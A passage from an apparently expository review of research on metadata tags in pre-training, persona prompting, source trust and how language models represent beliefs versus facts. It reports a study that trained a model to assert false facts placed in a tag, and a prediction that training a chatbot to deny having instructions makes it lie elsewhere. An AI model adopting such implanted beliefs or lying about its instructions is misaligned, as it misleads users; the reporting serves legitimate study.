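Fan and colleagues tested which tags work. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. Some models got full web addresses, some got a score from 0 to 5 for educational value, and some got labels for topic and format. Nine-tenths of the documents had tags, and the untagged tenth was mixed in throughout training.

Only web addresses made the model better at predicting its training text. On nine general tests, with five worked examples in each prompt, the model trained with addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. With no worked examples, the advantage shrank to 46.9% against 46.7%. Fan and colleagues also tried MeCo's schedule, with its separate cooldown, and found no gain on these tests. They suggest that differences in the text, the model or the testing software might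 explain why their results conflict with those of Gao and colleagues. They measured prediction and steering, but did not use TruthfulQA.

In their experiments, labelling documents with a score for educational value didn't speed up training, and adding the score to the web address eliminated the address's benefit. This is discouraging, because the score indicates more directly than an address how seriously to take a document. However, it measures usefulness for teaching rather than accuracy, and the documents had already been selected for quality, so the scores may have added little information.

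*Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that quality scores and subject labels speed up training if they are fine-grained enough. Putting the label after the document, so that the model has to predict it, can also help. According to the paper, nobody yet clearly understands why any of this works.

One harm from tags is better understood. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages generated by known rules, with tags that gave information about the rules behind each text. When tested without tags, models that had trained with them were worse than ordinary models at inferring this information from a short prompt. With a long prompt they caught up, and then did better on the task itself. The paper's explanation is that training with tags impairs a model's ability to work out the context from limited evidence. This fits Fan and colleagues'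 finding that the benefit appeared only with worked examples. It is also a problem for getting truthful answers without tags, since people tend to ask chatbots short questions and don't say what kind of source the answer should come from.

Labels that don't speed up training can still steer. Fan and colleagues found this for topic and format, and they strengthened the effect with a method called *classifier-free guidance*. The model computes a score for every possible next token twice, once with the tag and once without. The program then uses

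score without tag + *γ* × (score with tag − score without tag).

When *γ* is 0, the tag has no effect. A value of 1 gives the model's normal labelled output, and higher values exaggerate the difference the tag makes. Fan and colleagues mostly used 1.5. They warn that the exaggerated scores no longer give probabilities that reflect the model's uncertainty, so a strongly steered answer is not a measure of what the model believes.

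Some developers have adopted tags despite the mixed evidence. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, describes placing each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text. At first the model had to predict both the tags and the text, and later only the text. The report justifies this by citing research on faster and more efficient learning, which concerns how well a model predicts text.

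### When the right answer depends on the source

In the tests so far, each question had one right answer. But the school year starts in September in the United States and at another time in Australia, and a model that has learned both facts may still give everyone the answer "September". *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested whether tags help a model choose between such answers.

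Researchers trained models from scratch on English-language news, giving each 41.9 billion tokens. In the main comparison, half the models saw each article's web address, country and continent before its text, and the other half saw the same kind of articles without these labels. To test the models, the researchers wrote 1,700 questions that don't name a place, such as which agency releases census numbers. For each question, they chose two countries with different answers and showed the model the question twice, once with each country's tag. A pair counted as a switch if the model's scores moved towards the locally correct answer both times.

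With tags in the prompt, the results were:

| Parameters | Switches after ordinary training | Switches after training with tags |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 6.04% | 7.78% |
| 3 billion | 21.36% | 24.13% |

Training with tags therefore improved steering by 1.74 points in the smaller model and 2.77 in the larger one. Model size had a much larger effect, though even the best model failed to switch in three-quarters of the pairs. Mukherjee and colleagues also report larger accuracy gains on these questions, of 6.7 and 9.2 points, but they compared a model with tags in both training and prompt to one with tags in neither, which mixes the effect of training with the effect of telling the model which country is meant.

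Tags also improved prediction. Perplexity on new articles was lowest when the model had tags both in training and at test time, and the tags at test time appeared to help more. The web address alone gave nearly the full benefit, probably because it always identifies the outlet and often the country. When Mukherjee and colleagues left out all the articles from one continent, predictions for that continent got worse, whatever tags they supplied.

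MAPLE could not have tested whether a model is truthful without labels. Without a tag, the two prompts in a pair are identical, so the switching rate is zero by design. Both answers in a pair are also true in their own country. A model that switched from "round" to "flat" when given the Flat Earth Society's web address would be using the same skill that MAPLE measures, and would be correctly predicting what that site says.

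### Do models learn which tags to trust?

Tags would make unlabelled answers more truthful only if a model learned that some tags go with reliable text, and then learned more from documents that carry them. *Meta- (out-of-context) learning in neural networks* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) directly tested whether models do this. Its models are now old and small, but its design is still the clearest available.

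They wrote six questions with answers about each of 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings. For example, if Cleopatra became "xyz", the training text would include the question "When was xyz born?" with the answer "1st century BC". Definitions in separate training examples stated whom a string stood for. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, so the model could learn what the tags meant only from the training text.

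Fine-tuning had two stages:

| Stage | Tag | What the definition said | Questions and answers in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable | The right person | Yes |
| 1 | Unreliable | The wrong person | Yes |
| 2 | Reliable | A new person | No |
| 2 | Unreliable | A new person | No |

In the first stage, the model could discover that only definitions with one of the two tags fitted the answers. In the second, it learned new definitions, for example that "bgn" was Darwin under the reliable tag and that "qwe" was Curie under the unreliable one. Nothing else in the training text mentioned "bgn" or "qwe", so the evidence fitted both definitions equally well. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then asked questions about the new strings, with no tag or definition in the prompt.

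The model answered as if "bgn" was Darwin more often than as if "qwe" was Curie. It had learned more from definitions with the reliable tag, though it also learned something from the others. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning* in later versions of the paper, because the model had learned how much to learn from each kind of text, although no training step targeted this. The main result comes from a model with 2.8 billion parameters and is averaged over 20 runs with different random strings. They show the gap in graphs, not as a single figure. It was considerably wider when they asked for the person's name than when they asked about birth dates or occupations.

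In a further test, the reliable tag sometimes marked false definitions, and the unreliable tag marked true ones equally often. When the tags carried no information, the model ignored them. When they were right about 95% of the time, it absorbed *false* definitions with the reliable tag more than *true* ones with the unreliable tag, even though the training text contained answers that contradicted the false ones. A reader who trusts a good reference book would probably do the same, and would also absorb its occasional errors.

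The effect doesn't depend on what a model already knows about famous people. In a toy version, each string stood for a number from 0 to 99, and the model had to answer questions about whether that number was in a list of eight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a very small model on this from scratch 50 times and found the same preference for the reliable tag. They found it in an image classifier too. But in the toy version, the definitions made no difference when the model was given more than 12 training questions per string, because it could then answer almost perfectly without them.

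#### What might cause the effect

Krasheninnikov's 2024 summary, *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, discusses three explanations. The simplest is that the model learns that one tag means "is" and the other means "isn't". This would let the model interpret a tagged definition in its prompt, but it doesn't explain why training on the definition should change the model's later answers by a different amount depending on the tag.

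The second explanation is that the model stores all the definitions but learns to retrieve only the reliable ones. If so, a probe should be able to find the stored definitions. When the definitions were written in the order tag, string, name, the probe could not find them, although the effect was present.

The third concerns the adjustments that training makes to the model's internal settings. In the first stage, the adjustment that helps the model predict a reliable definition comes to resemble the one that helps it answer questions about the defined string, so learning a new reliable definition also improves the related answers. Measurements partly support this. After the first stage, the two adjustments pointed in more similar directions for reliable definitions than for unreliable ones, but a distance-based measure of similarity did not show this difference.

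#### From random strings to the web

This experiment was very different from pre-training on the web. The models were trained on the first-stage examples 20 times, whereas pre-training usually uses most text once or a few times. The effect disappeared when the definition gave the person's name before the string. It also tended to weaken as the researchers increased the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each adjustment. Their main runs used at most about 16,000 tokens per batch, while Gao and colleagues used 4 million. But the effect was stronger in larger models, and it appeared in Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say that someone should try to reproduce it with the kind of data real language models learn from.

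Another problem would remain even with more realistic data. In the experiment, a tag was "reliable" if its definitions agreed with the answers elsewhere in the training text. Those answers happened to be true, but on the web, a site that repeats popular misconceptions will also agree with much other text. A model that learned which sources to trust from this kind of agreement would be as vulnerable to shared errors as truth-discovery algorithms are.

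Gao and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who mixed invented biographies with unrelated text. Putting a special token before the biographies helped the model memorise them. That supports the idea that models can learn which text is worth storing, but the token marked useful text, and no rival source made false claims. *The SMeL Test* (2025) does use rival sources. It gives trained models documents of very different quality, each with a web address, and asks them to resolve contradictions or leave out what untrustworthy sources say. Because the documents are in the prompt, the test measures how a model uses source labels in the prompt, not how much it absorbed from each source in training.

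In the most recent test, Sutradhar and Roger (2026, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*) deliberately trained an 8-billion-parameter model to trust a tag regardless of its content. They fine-tuned it on documents about thousands of invented facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its invented fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked simple questions about it. The original model treated the fact as its own knowledge, without citing the tag, in 9% of answers. This rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

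This is steering, since the false fact has to be in the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger added ordinary conversations to the training data to keep the model's other answers unchanged. They also mixed in documents whose tags held true facts, so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign that what followed was false. They did not test whether the model could learn to trust one tag more than another. Their results show that a model can learn to assert what a tag contains, even when it would otherwise have rejected the claim.

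## Does asking for a truthful speaker produce truthful answers?

A label in the prompt can also steer a model that was never trained with labels. Gao and colleagues did this slightly with an invented fact-checking web address. People do much the same when they begin a prompt with "You are an expert in nutrition". This is *speaker conditioning* at the time of use, in which the prompt names or suggests a writer and the model continues as that writer would.

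An idealised model would handle such a prompt by averaging over possible writers:

*P*(answer | prompt) = Σ *P*(writer | prompt) × *P*(answer | writer, prompt)

The model's prediction is a weighted sum over every kind of writer who might have produced the text so far. Adding "You are a physicist" gives more weight to writers who sound like physicists, but it doesn't add any knowledge of physics. If the prompt makes answers more truthful, the model must already have learned which writers tend to be right.

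### Language models as models of writers

Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, claims that a language model predicting the next word sometimes forms a partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of whoever wrote the text, and that this representation affects what the model writes next.

Andreas illustrates this with a toy encyclopedia. One type of author believes a set of statements A, another believes a different set B, and a third believes everything in both, even where they contradict each other. Each article has a single author and lists ten statements. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 articles without telling it who wrote which. Of the articles the model produced, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A linear probe on the model's activations, taken partway through an article, identified the type of author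 with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for articles by the first type of author, it produced statements from A 89% of the time.

Nothing in this encyclopedia shows whether A or B is true. The model learned who believes what and could write as either author. Andreas argues that we shouldn't expect a model trained on writers who disagree to have beliefs of its own, because the beliefs belong only to the authors it represents.

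Real training text contains more clues about who is reliable. Andreas cites a test by Lin and colleagues on TruthfulQA. Their prompt attributed the answers to a "Professor Smith" who had thought about them carefully, and it included some truthful answers to other questions. With this prompt, the share of truthful answers rose from about 38% to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions, so the model must have been able to give some true answers that it didn't give by default. We can't tell whether the professor or the sample answers contributed more to the improvement, and about 42% of the answers were still untruthful.

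### The assistant as a character

That test used a model with no settled voice. Chatbots have one, and Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply Andreas's idea to it. They describe the assistant that users talk to as a character the language model has learned to write. The formal statement of the persona selection model has four parts:

1. Pre-training teaches a model many possible characters, some more probable than others.
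2. Later training provides evidence about which of them the assistant is. If the assistant answers *x* with *y* in a training example, characters who would have said *y* become more probable.
3. The result is still a range of characters, so the conversation can shift it further.
4. To predict what a chatbot will do, one should ask what the assistant would do, as the language model represents it.

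The second part is Bayes' rule applied to characters. The new probability of a character *c* is proportional to *P*(*c*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*).

If this view is right, training a model on one narrow habit can change what it asserts about unrelated subjects. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds. The model then sometimes answered other questions as if it were the 19th century, and said that the United States has 38 states. The training contained no false claim about the number of states, but a person who uses those bird names probably lived when the country had fewer states.

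Marks and colleagues also predict that training a model to tell small lies will lead it to lie in other situations. If a developer wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential, training it to claim that it has none should make the assistant character more willing to lie. Training it to say that it can't reveal them should not have this effect.

They also distinguish two kinds of mistake, which matters for persona prompts. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or the author may not know the boiling point. A prompt that asks for a better-informed character can fix the first kind of mistake but not the second. A model that has only been pre-trained probably makes many mistakes of the first kind, because it often continues text as a writer who is wrong. If fine-tuning has already selected a knowledgeable and honest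 assistant, fewer of these mistakes remain, and calling the assistant an expert should add little.

Marks and colleagues don't know how complete their account is. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a harmful one. It chose the outcome that led to the harmless task 88% of the time and the outcome that led to the harmful task 1% of the time. The underlying pre-trained model showed no such preference across many versions of the test. The assistant's preferences apparently affected text it was supposed to write as someone else, so speaker conditioning may not fully replace one speaker with another.

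### Do truthful writers have something in common?

No source in the training text is right about everything. A model that has learned that one site is reliable on vaccines and another on tax law doesn't yet have a general idea of a truthful speaker. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that a model can form this idea because truthful sources share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. Under this *persona hypothesis*, the model groups these sources together, works out from a prompt whether the speaker belongs to the group, and answers accordingly.

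If so, the model should show signs of its choice before it answers. Joshi and colleagues gave TruthfulQA questions to Alpaca, an early fine-tuned model. They trained linear probes to predict whether each answer would be truthful from the model's activations as it processed the question. The best probe reached an F1 score of about 65%. F1 combines the share of cases of a given kind that a classifier finds with the share of its reports that are correct. A probe that used only activations from the standard instruction preceding the question did no better than chance.

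The result is modest. Joshi and colleagues suggest the probe was probably detecting the question's style or a false assumption in it. A model might react to a question that sounds like folklore without representing any speaker.

Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some TruthfulQA questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automatic judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before fine-tuning and 74% after. Fine-tuning on untruthful answers lowered the figure to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't help. They conclude that the model had learned to answer as a truthful speaker, since the training answers contained no facts that would help with the test. But they acknowledge that it may also have learned that "no" is often the right reply. On 83 questions about misconceptions from another source, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only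 from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. The evidence is therefore stronger for untruthfulness generalising than for truthfulness.

#### The arithmetic experiment

Joshi and colleagues trained small models from scratch on invented arithmetic to test whether shared features are necessary. They gave each operator two meanings and picked one at random as the true one. For example, if the true meaning was addition and the false one subtraction, the true answer for 3 and 2 was 5 and the false answer was 1. Every equation began with the name of the agent that produced it. A truthful agent used an operator's true meaning at least 80% of the time, and an untruthful agent used it at most 20% of the time.

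The training data contained seven agents, A to G, and four operators. A, B and C used all four operators, but D, E, F and G used only the first three. The experiment tested what the model would predict when D, E, F or G used the fourth.

In one version of the data, A and B were truthful on every operator and C on none. The model predicted true answers for G, which had been truthful on the first three operators, and false answers for D, which had not. In the other version, A, B and C were each truthful on only two operators, with little overlap. Each operator's true meaning still appeared in the data, but no group of agents was reliably truthful. The model tended to predict false answers for G, because the agent most similar to G got the last operator wrong.

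Joshi and colleagues then probed the internals of the model from the first version. For G, a probe recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false answer 79% of the time. For D, the figures were 93% and 96%. Probes for an unrelated answer succeeded only 24 to 48% of the time. The model apparently computed both answers and output one or the other depending on the agent.

The experiment supports the claim that a model can extend an agent's reliability to a new subject if reliable agents form a group. But it doesn't show that the model recognised the group as truthful. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so nothing in the equations made A and B right and C wrong. The model learned which agents agree with one another, and would have learned the same thing if the researchers had called C the truthful one. The same ambiguity prevents truth-discovery algorithms from distinguishing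 reliable sources from reliably wrong ones. Joshi and colleagues claim only to have shown that some features group truthful agents together, and they say these features may be superficial.

### Experiments with expert personas

Most experiments on speaker conditioning in chatbots use prompts that specify an expert, not explicitly a truthful person. An early paper, *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023), tested personas on four families of models with 2,410 factual questions and found no improvement over prompts without a persona.

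*Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested expert personas on nine open-weight models across 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. One task was TruthfulQA, for which the prompt cast the model as an expert in fact-checking. A persona counted as a success if it helped or made no significant difference, which happened in 78 to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of expert. In the best case, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters improved on 37% of tasks and got worse on none. Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, when cast as an expert in a very narrow field, improved on 11% of tasks and got worse on 22%.

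Giving a model an irrelevant name or favourite colour also lowered its accuracy, by almost 30 percentage points in the worst case. Luz de Araujo and colleagues chose to report the most harmful of several names or colours, so a typical one would lower accuracy less. Still, if a model simply inferred what a speaker knows, the speaker's favourite colour shouldn't make it worse at mathematics.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that expert personas consistently lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with the shortest expert description and 66.3% with a long one. The same kind of prompt improved the format and tone of written answers, and a "safety monitor" persona made models refuse more harmful requests. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona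 shifts a model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

An expert persona can also make answers sound more authoritative without making them more accurate. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, put 1,140 open-ended questions to GPT-4o mini, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which prompt had produced them:

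| Prompt | Accuracy | Depth of expertise | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 |
| Expert chosen to suit the question | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

Grades given by a model are a weak measure of factual accuracy, since the grader may share the mistakes of the model it is grading. But accuracy scores didn't rise with the persona, as they should have if confident, technical prose were enough to fool the grader.

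Some personas do have large effects. In *The Persona Paradox* (2026), Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues tested five medical language models on 1,466 emergency patients with suspected strokes and 201 routine cases. The models chose between self-care, routine care and emergency care. Adding one sentence that cast the model as an emergency doctor or nurse raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points on the emergency cases, but lowered it by about 10 on the routine ones. A model would produce this pattern if it simply recommended emergency care more often, even with no gain in medical knowledge. Abdullahi and colleagues describe personas as "behavioral priors", which shift a model's decisions in a direction that may or may not suit the case.

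These results fit the distinction between a character's mistakes and an author's. Most of the tests used exam questions or requests for advice, which a fine-tuned model is already trained to answer correctly and gets wrong mainly because it lacks the knowledge. In the early TruthfulQA result, the model often gave the popular answer even though it had learned the right one. Few recent studies isolate that situation, so they don't rule out that persona prompts help with popular misconceptions, especially in models without fine-tuning.

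### When the experts are wrong too

Even a model that imitated experts perfectly would repeat the errors they share. From the 1920s until 1956, biology textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes. Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan then reported the correct number, 46.

Imagine a model trained only on text from before 1956. Suppose that 98% of biologists who answer the question write 48, while only 30% of other people do, because most of them guess some other number. If a plain question leads the model to give a 10% probability to the writer being a biologist, the probability that it answers 48 is

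0.10 × 0.98 + 0.90 × 0.30 = 0.37.

Now the user adds "You are a leading biologist", which raises the probability of a biologist to 95%. The probability of answering 48 becomes

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.95.

The prompt has worked as intended, but it has made the false answer much more likely. The same prompt would help with a superstition that biologists reject, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. Speaker conditioning can therefore correct mistakes that the chosen speaker wouldn't make, but it reinforces any that the speaker would.

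Asking for "someone who is never wrong" doesn't obviously solve the problem. Nobody who wrote the training text fits that description, so the model has to extrapolate from the writers who come closest, who are biologists when the question is how many chromosomes humans have. The persona hypothesis has the same limit, because Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most experts in a field agree on. By that definition, 48 was the truthful answer in 1950, even though the correct number is 46.

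### Can a model do better than its sources?

One reply is that a model learns from many people and can be right more often than any of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when this is possible for a model that only imitates. If several sources answer the same questions and the model reproduces their answers in the proportions it saw, it can't beat the best source. If the sources are right 80%, 60% and 40% of the time, the model will be right 60% of the time.

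The result changes if the model picks only its most probable answer. Programs control this with a setting called *temperature*, written *τ*, which raises each probability to the power 1/*τ* and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities stay the same, while close to 0 the model almost always gives the most probable answer, as in a vote among the sources.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by training models on the moves of human chess players rated below a set limit. At a temperature near zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 played at about 1500. Weak players make different blunders, so choosing the most likely move tends to remove them. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to less variety in those players' moves, which left fewer errors to cancel out.

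Abreu, Zhang and colleagues found a larger gain with invented facts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025). They simulated 100 sources that were each right about only 20% of the facts and made their errors independently. A small language model fine-tuned on the sources' writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of zero. Most statements about a given fact were false, but the false ones gave many different answers, so the right answer was usually still the most common.

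Pooling of this kind works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. Otherwise, a low temperature makes the most common wrong answer even more likely. In the earlier example of the smashed mirror, the model predicts bad luck 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. In the chromosome example, the vote among biologists would almost certainly produce 48.

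Abreu and colleagues accept that people often share misconceptions, and describe a second way to beat one's sources, which is to rely on different people for different subjects. For two sources *a* and *b*, this requires that the average over test questions of

(*r*ₐ − *r*_b) × (*g*ₐ − *g*_b)

be greater than zero. Here *r* is how well a source answers a question and *g* is the probability that a statement on it comes from that source. In other words, people must tend to write more about the things they know better. Lawyers do write more about law than cryptographers do, so ordinary text often meets this condition. An expert persona tries to achieve the same thing by hand, by giving more weight to the people who know the subject. Neither helps if those people are all wrong.

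The third way is to combine facts that no single source has put together. One source might give the town where a person was born, and another the country that town is in. A model that learned both could name the country of birth, although neither source states it. Combining facts could in principle correct an error that all experts share, if the text also contained observations that conflicted with it. Abreu and colleagues didn't test that, because the sources in this part of their study never stated anything false. Even if the model trained on text from before 1956 had worked out that humans have 46 chromosomes, asking for a leading biologist's answer would still favour 48, because that is what the biologist would have said.

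## Do models represent a character's belief separately from the facts?

Predicting a leading biologist's mistaken answer does no harm if the model also keeps track of the right answer and gives each one when asked for it. Researchers test this by telling a model that someone holds a false belief, then asking what the person believes and what is true. Some have also altered a model's internal state to see which answer changes.

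### Acknowledging a false belief

Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024), in *Belief in the Machine*, introduced a benchmark called KaBLE, which has 1,000 short statements, half true and half false, each put into 13 kinds of question. One kind asks whether the statement is true. In another, the user says "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" A third asks the same about someone else, such as Mary. The right answer to both belief questions is always "yes", even when the statement is false, because a person can believe something false.

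The published version of the study covered 24 models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) gives these averages, in which "newer" means released in or after May 2024:

| | Older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when the user's belief is false instead of true | 38.6% | 34.3% |
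| Drop when another person's belief is false instead of true | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models acknowledged 95% of false beliefs held by other people but only 62.6% of those held by the user, according to *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* (Dolan, 2025). When they failed, they tended to correct the user instead of answering the question. This is the reverse of factual sycophancy, because the model puts its own view in place of the user's.

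These "newer" models are now old, and included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek R1, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *The language models used by tools such as ChatGPT fail to identify*. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated the first-person test on ten open-weight models, some from 2026, but tested none of the leading closed ones. They still found the weakness, with accuracy on "I believe" prompts 28 percentage points lower for false claims than for true ones.

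They also replaced "believe" with 17 other expressions, and the gap changed a great deal. It was 50 points for "I vaguely remember" and 49 for "I am certain". Part of the first gap may reflect the meaning of "remember", since strictly speaking nobody can remember something that never happened. For "I seriously doubt", models instead did 14 points better when the claim was false. These results would make sense if the models were checking the claim instead of answering the question. Someone who doubts a false claim is right, so a model that checks the claim will tend to say yes.

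The models' written reasoning supports this explanation. About 43% of the sampled reasoning traces checked whether the claim was true. When the claim was false, the traces that checked it led to the right answer 25.1% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those that didn't. Accuracy on false claims, averaged over "believe" and three similar expressions, was 48.3% with the original prompt. It rose to 80.7% when Nguyen and Salim added an instruction forbidding fact-checking, and fell to 37.2% when they added one requiring it. They conclude that the models can report a user's false belief but confuse this task with checking the claim.

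That is probably right, though the effect of the instruction alone doesn't prove it. The correct answer to all of these questions is "yes", so an instruction that only made models more likely to say yes would also raise the score. The third-person results are better evidence because the newer models succeeded there without a special instruction.

KaBLE states the belief outright, whereas the classic false-belief test from psychology requires inferring it. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models on such stories and found that 34% were sensitive to what the character knew, with larger models more so. Both people and models were also more likely to attribute a false belief when the text used "John thinks" than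 when it described where John looks, apparently because the word "thinks" itself hints that John is wrong.

Critics have long suspected that models pass such tests by recognising a familiar story, since small changes to the story made earlier models fail. Models that reason before answering seem to handle these changes better. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that they failed completely on only two of the variations. But many kinds of computation can produce right answers, so several groups have examined the models' internals.

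### Reading two points of view from one model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral 7B, a small open model, stories such as this one. Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk without Noor seeing. The story ends with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", which Noor believes but which is false.

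They trained linear probes on the model's *attention heads*, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One set of probes predicted whether the statement was true in the story, and another predicted whether Noor would think it was true. The first set worked on many heads. The second did no better than chance on most heads, but exceeded 80% accuracy on a group in the middle layers.

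Zhu and colleagues then pushed the activations of the most informative heads in the direction for "true for the character, false in the story". Accuracy on questions about false beliefs rose from 33% to 66%, while accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. Pushing the activations in random directions had almost no effect. The model had therefore represented Noor's view to some extent without using it much in its answers.

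*Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, a follow-up by Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, found that larger and fine-tuned models represent other people's beliefs better, but that these representations are sensitive to changes in the prompt.

### How a model looks up what Carla believes

A probe shows that information is present, but not how the model uses it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the steps Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters uses to track characters' beliefs. In a typical story, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a jar with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model is asked what Carla believes the cup contains.

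According to Prakash and colleagues, the model finds the answer as follows:

1. It marks each character, object and drink as the first or second of its kind.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the marks for Carla and the cup, next to the mark for "second drink".
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their marks to the end of the prompt. There, attention matches them with the copies stored at "coffee" and brings back "second drink".
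4. It uses "second drink" to find the word "coffee", and answers with that.

Steps 3 and 4 are *lookbacks*. In a lookback, the model keeps the same reference in two places and uses the later copy to find the earlier one and whatever is stored beside it. This is useful because the model processes a story without access to the questions that will follow.

The evidence comes from swapping internal states between two prompts. Prakash and colleagues wrote a second story in which Carla acts first and fills her cup with tea. They then ran the model on the original story again, but replaced its activations at the last token with those from the second story. When they swapped activations after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so the activations there already represented the word itself. When they swapped them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories.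 Those activations evidently represented "first drink", which is beer in the original story. That answer is hard to explain unless the model looks up drinks by their position.

If the story says that Bob can see what Carla does, he should know about the coffee too. The model handles this with another lookback, from the question to the sentence about who can see whom. Prakash and colleagues are less sure what information this lookback retrieves, though it appears to identify the character being watched.

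The lookbacks explain how a model works out which character knows what. But Carla's belief about her cup is true, so this story doesn't test how the model handles a belief that conflicts with the facts.

### Blue for Anna, red in reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) tests models on prompts in which a character's belief conflicts with the facts. The main prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is", or "The cup is". The models tested mostly answered blue to the first and red to the second. They usually answered red to the third as well, so they defaulted to reality when the sentence didn't specify whether it was about Anna's belief or the facts.

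A model could give these answers without tracking anyone's belief, so Steele and colleagues tried to make the obvious shortcuts fail:

- A model might repeat the last colour it read. They therefore put the two sentences in random order and checked whether accuracy depended on the order.
- It might copy whatever colour the prompt contains. Two colours in each prompt prevent this. On a harder test of what one person thinks another believes, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 94% when the prompt contained one colour and 28% when it contained two.
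- Models without fine-tuning needed a few worked examples before they answered reliably, and might have learned from them to copy the colour after a certain verb. The examples therefore used different verbs and sentence patterns from the test.

One experiment tested how large a model has to be to infer a character's belief from a story. Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben. The model must say what colour Carol thinks the cup is. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or depended on the order of events, while three with 7 billion succeeded in either order. The models came from five families, but only Qwen was tested at both sizes. The threshold also depends partly on prompting, since four worked examples raised the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 87% in either order. The examples did not help it with the conflict between blue and red,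 where it learned to rely on the order instead.

#### Swapping a slice of the internal state

Prakash and colleagues mostly swapped everything the model held at a token. Steele and colleagues looked for the smallest part that matters. Let *h* be the model's activations at some token of one prompt, and *d* its activations at the matching token of another prompt, the donor. They replace *h* with

*h* + *P*(*d* − *h*),

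where *P* picks out a few directions among the thousands available. Along those directions the model now has the donor's values, and everything else stays as it was. If the first prompt says Anna believes the cup is blue, the donor says red, and the swap changes the answer to red, then the slice that *P* picks out controls the answer.

Distributed alignment search finds *P* by adjusting it, without changing the model, until the swap produces the donor's answer as often as possible on a set of training prompts. Steele and colleagues then test the slice on new prompts and compare it with random slices of the same size.

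#### The value slot

They first applied this at the colour words. They trained a slice to control the answer about Anna's belief, then used the same slice on the question about reality. It had 89 to 95% as much control there as on the question it was trained for, though the average for OLMo-2, one of the three model families, was 87%. The result held at five depths within one model. It also held when materials replaced colours.

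Steele and colleagues call this slice the *value slot*. The model stores "blue", the colour Anna believes the cup to be, in the same format as "red", its real colour, so a probe that read only this slice couldn't be used to tell which is the fact.

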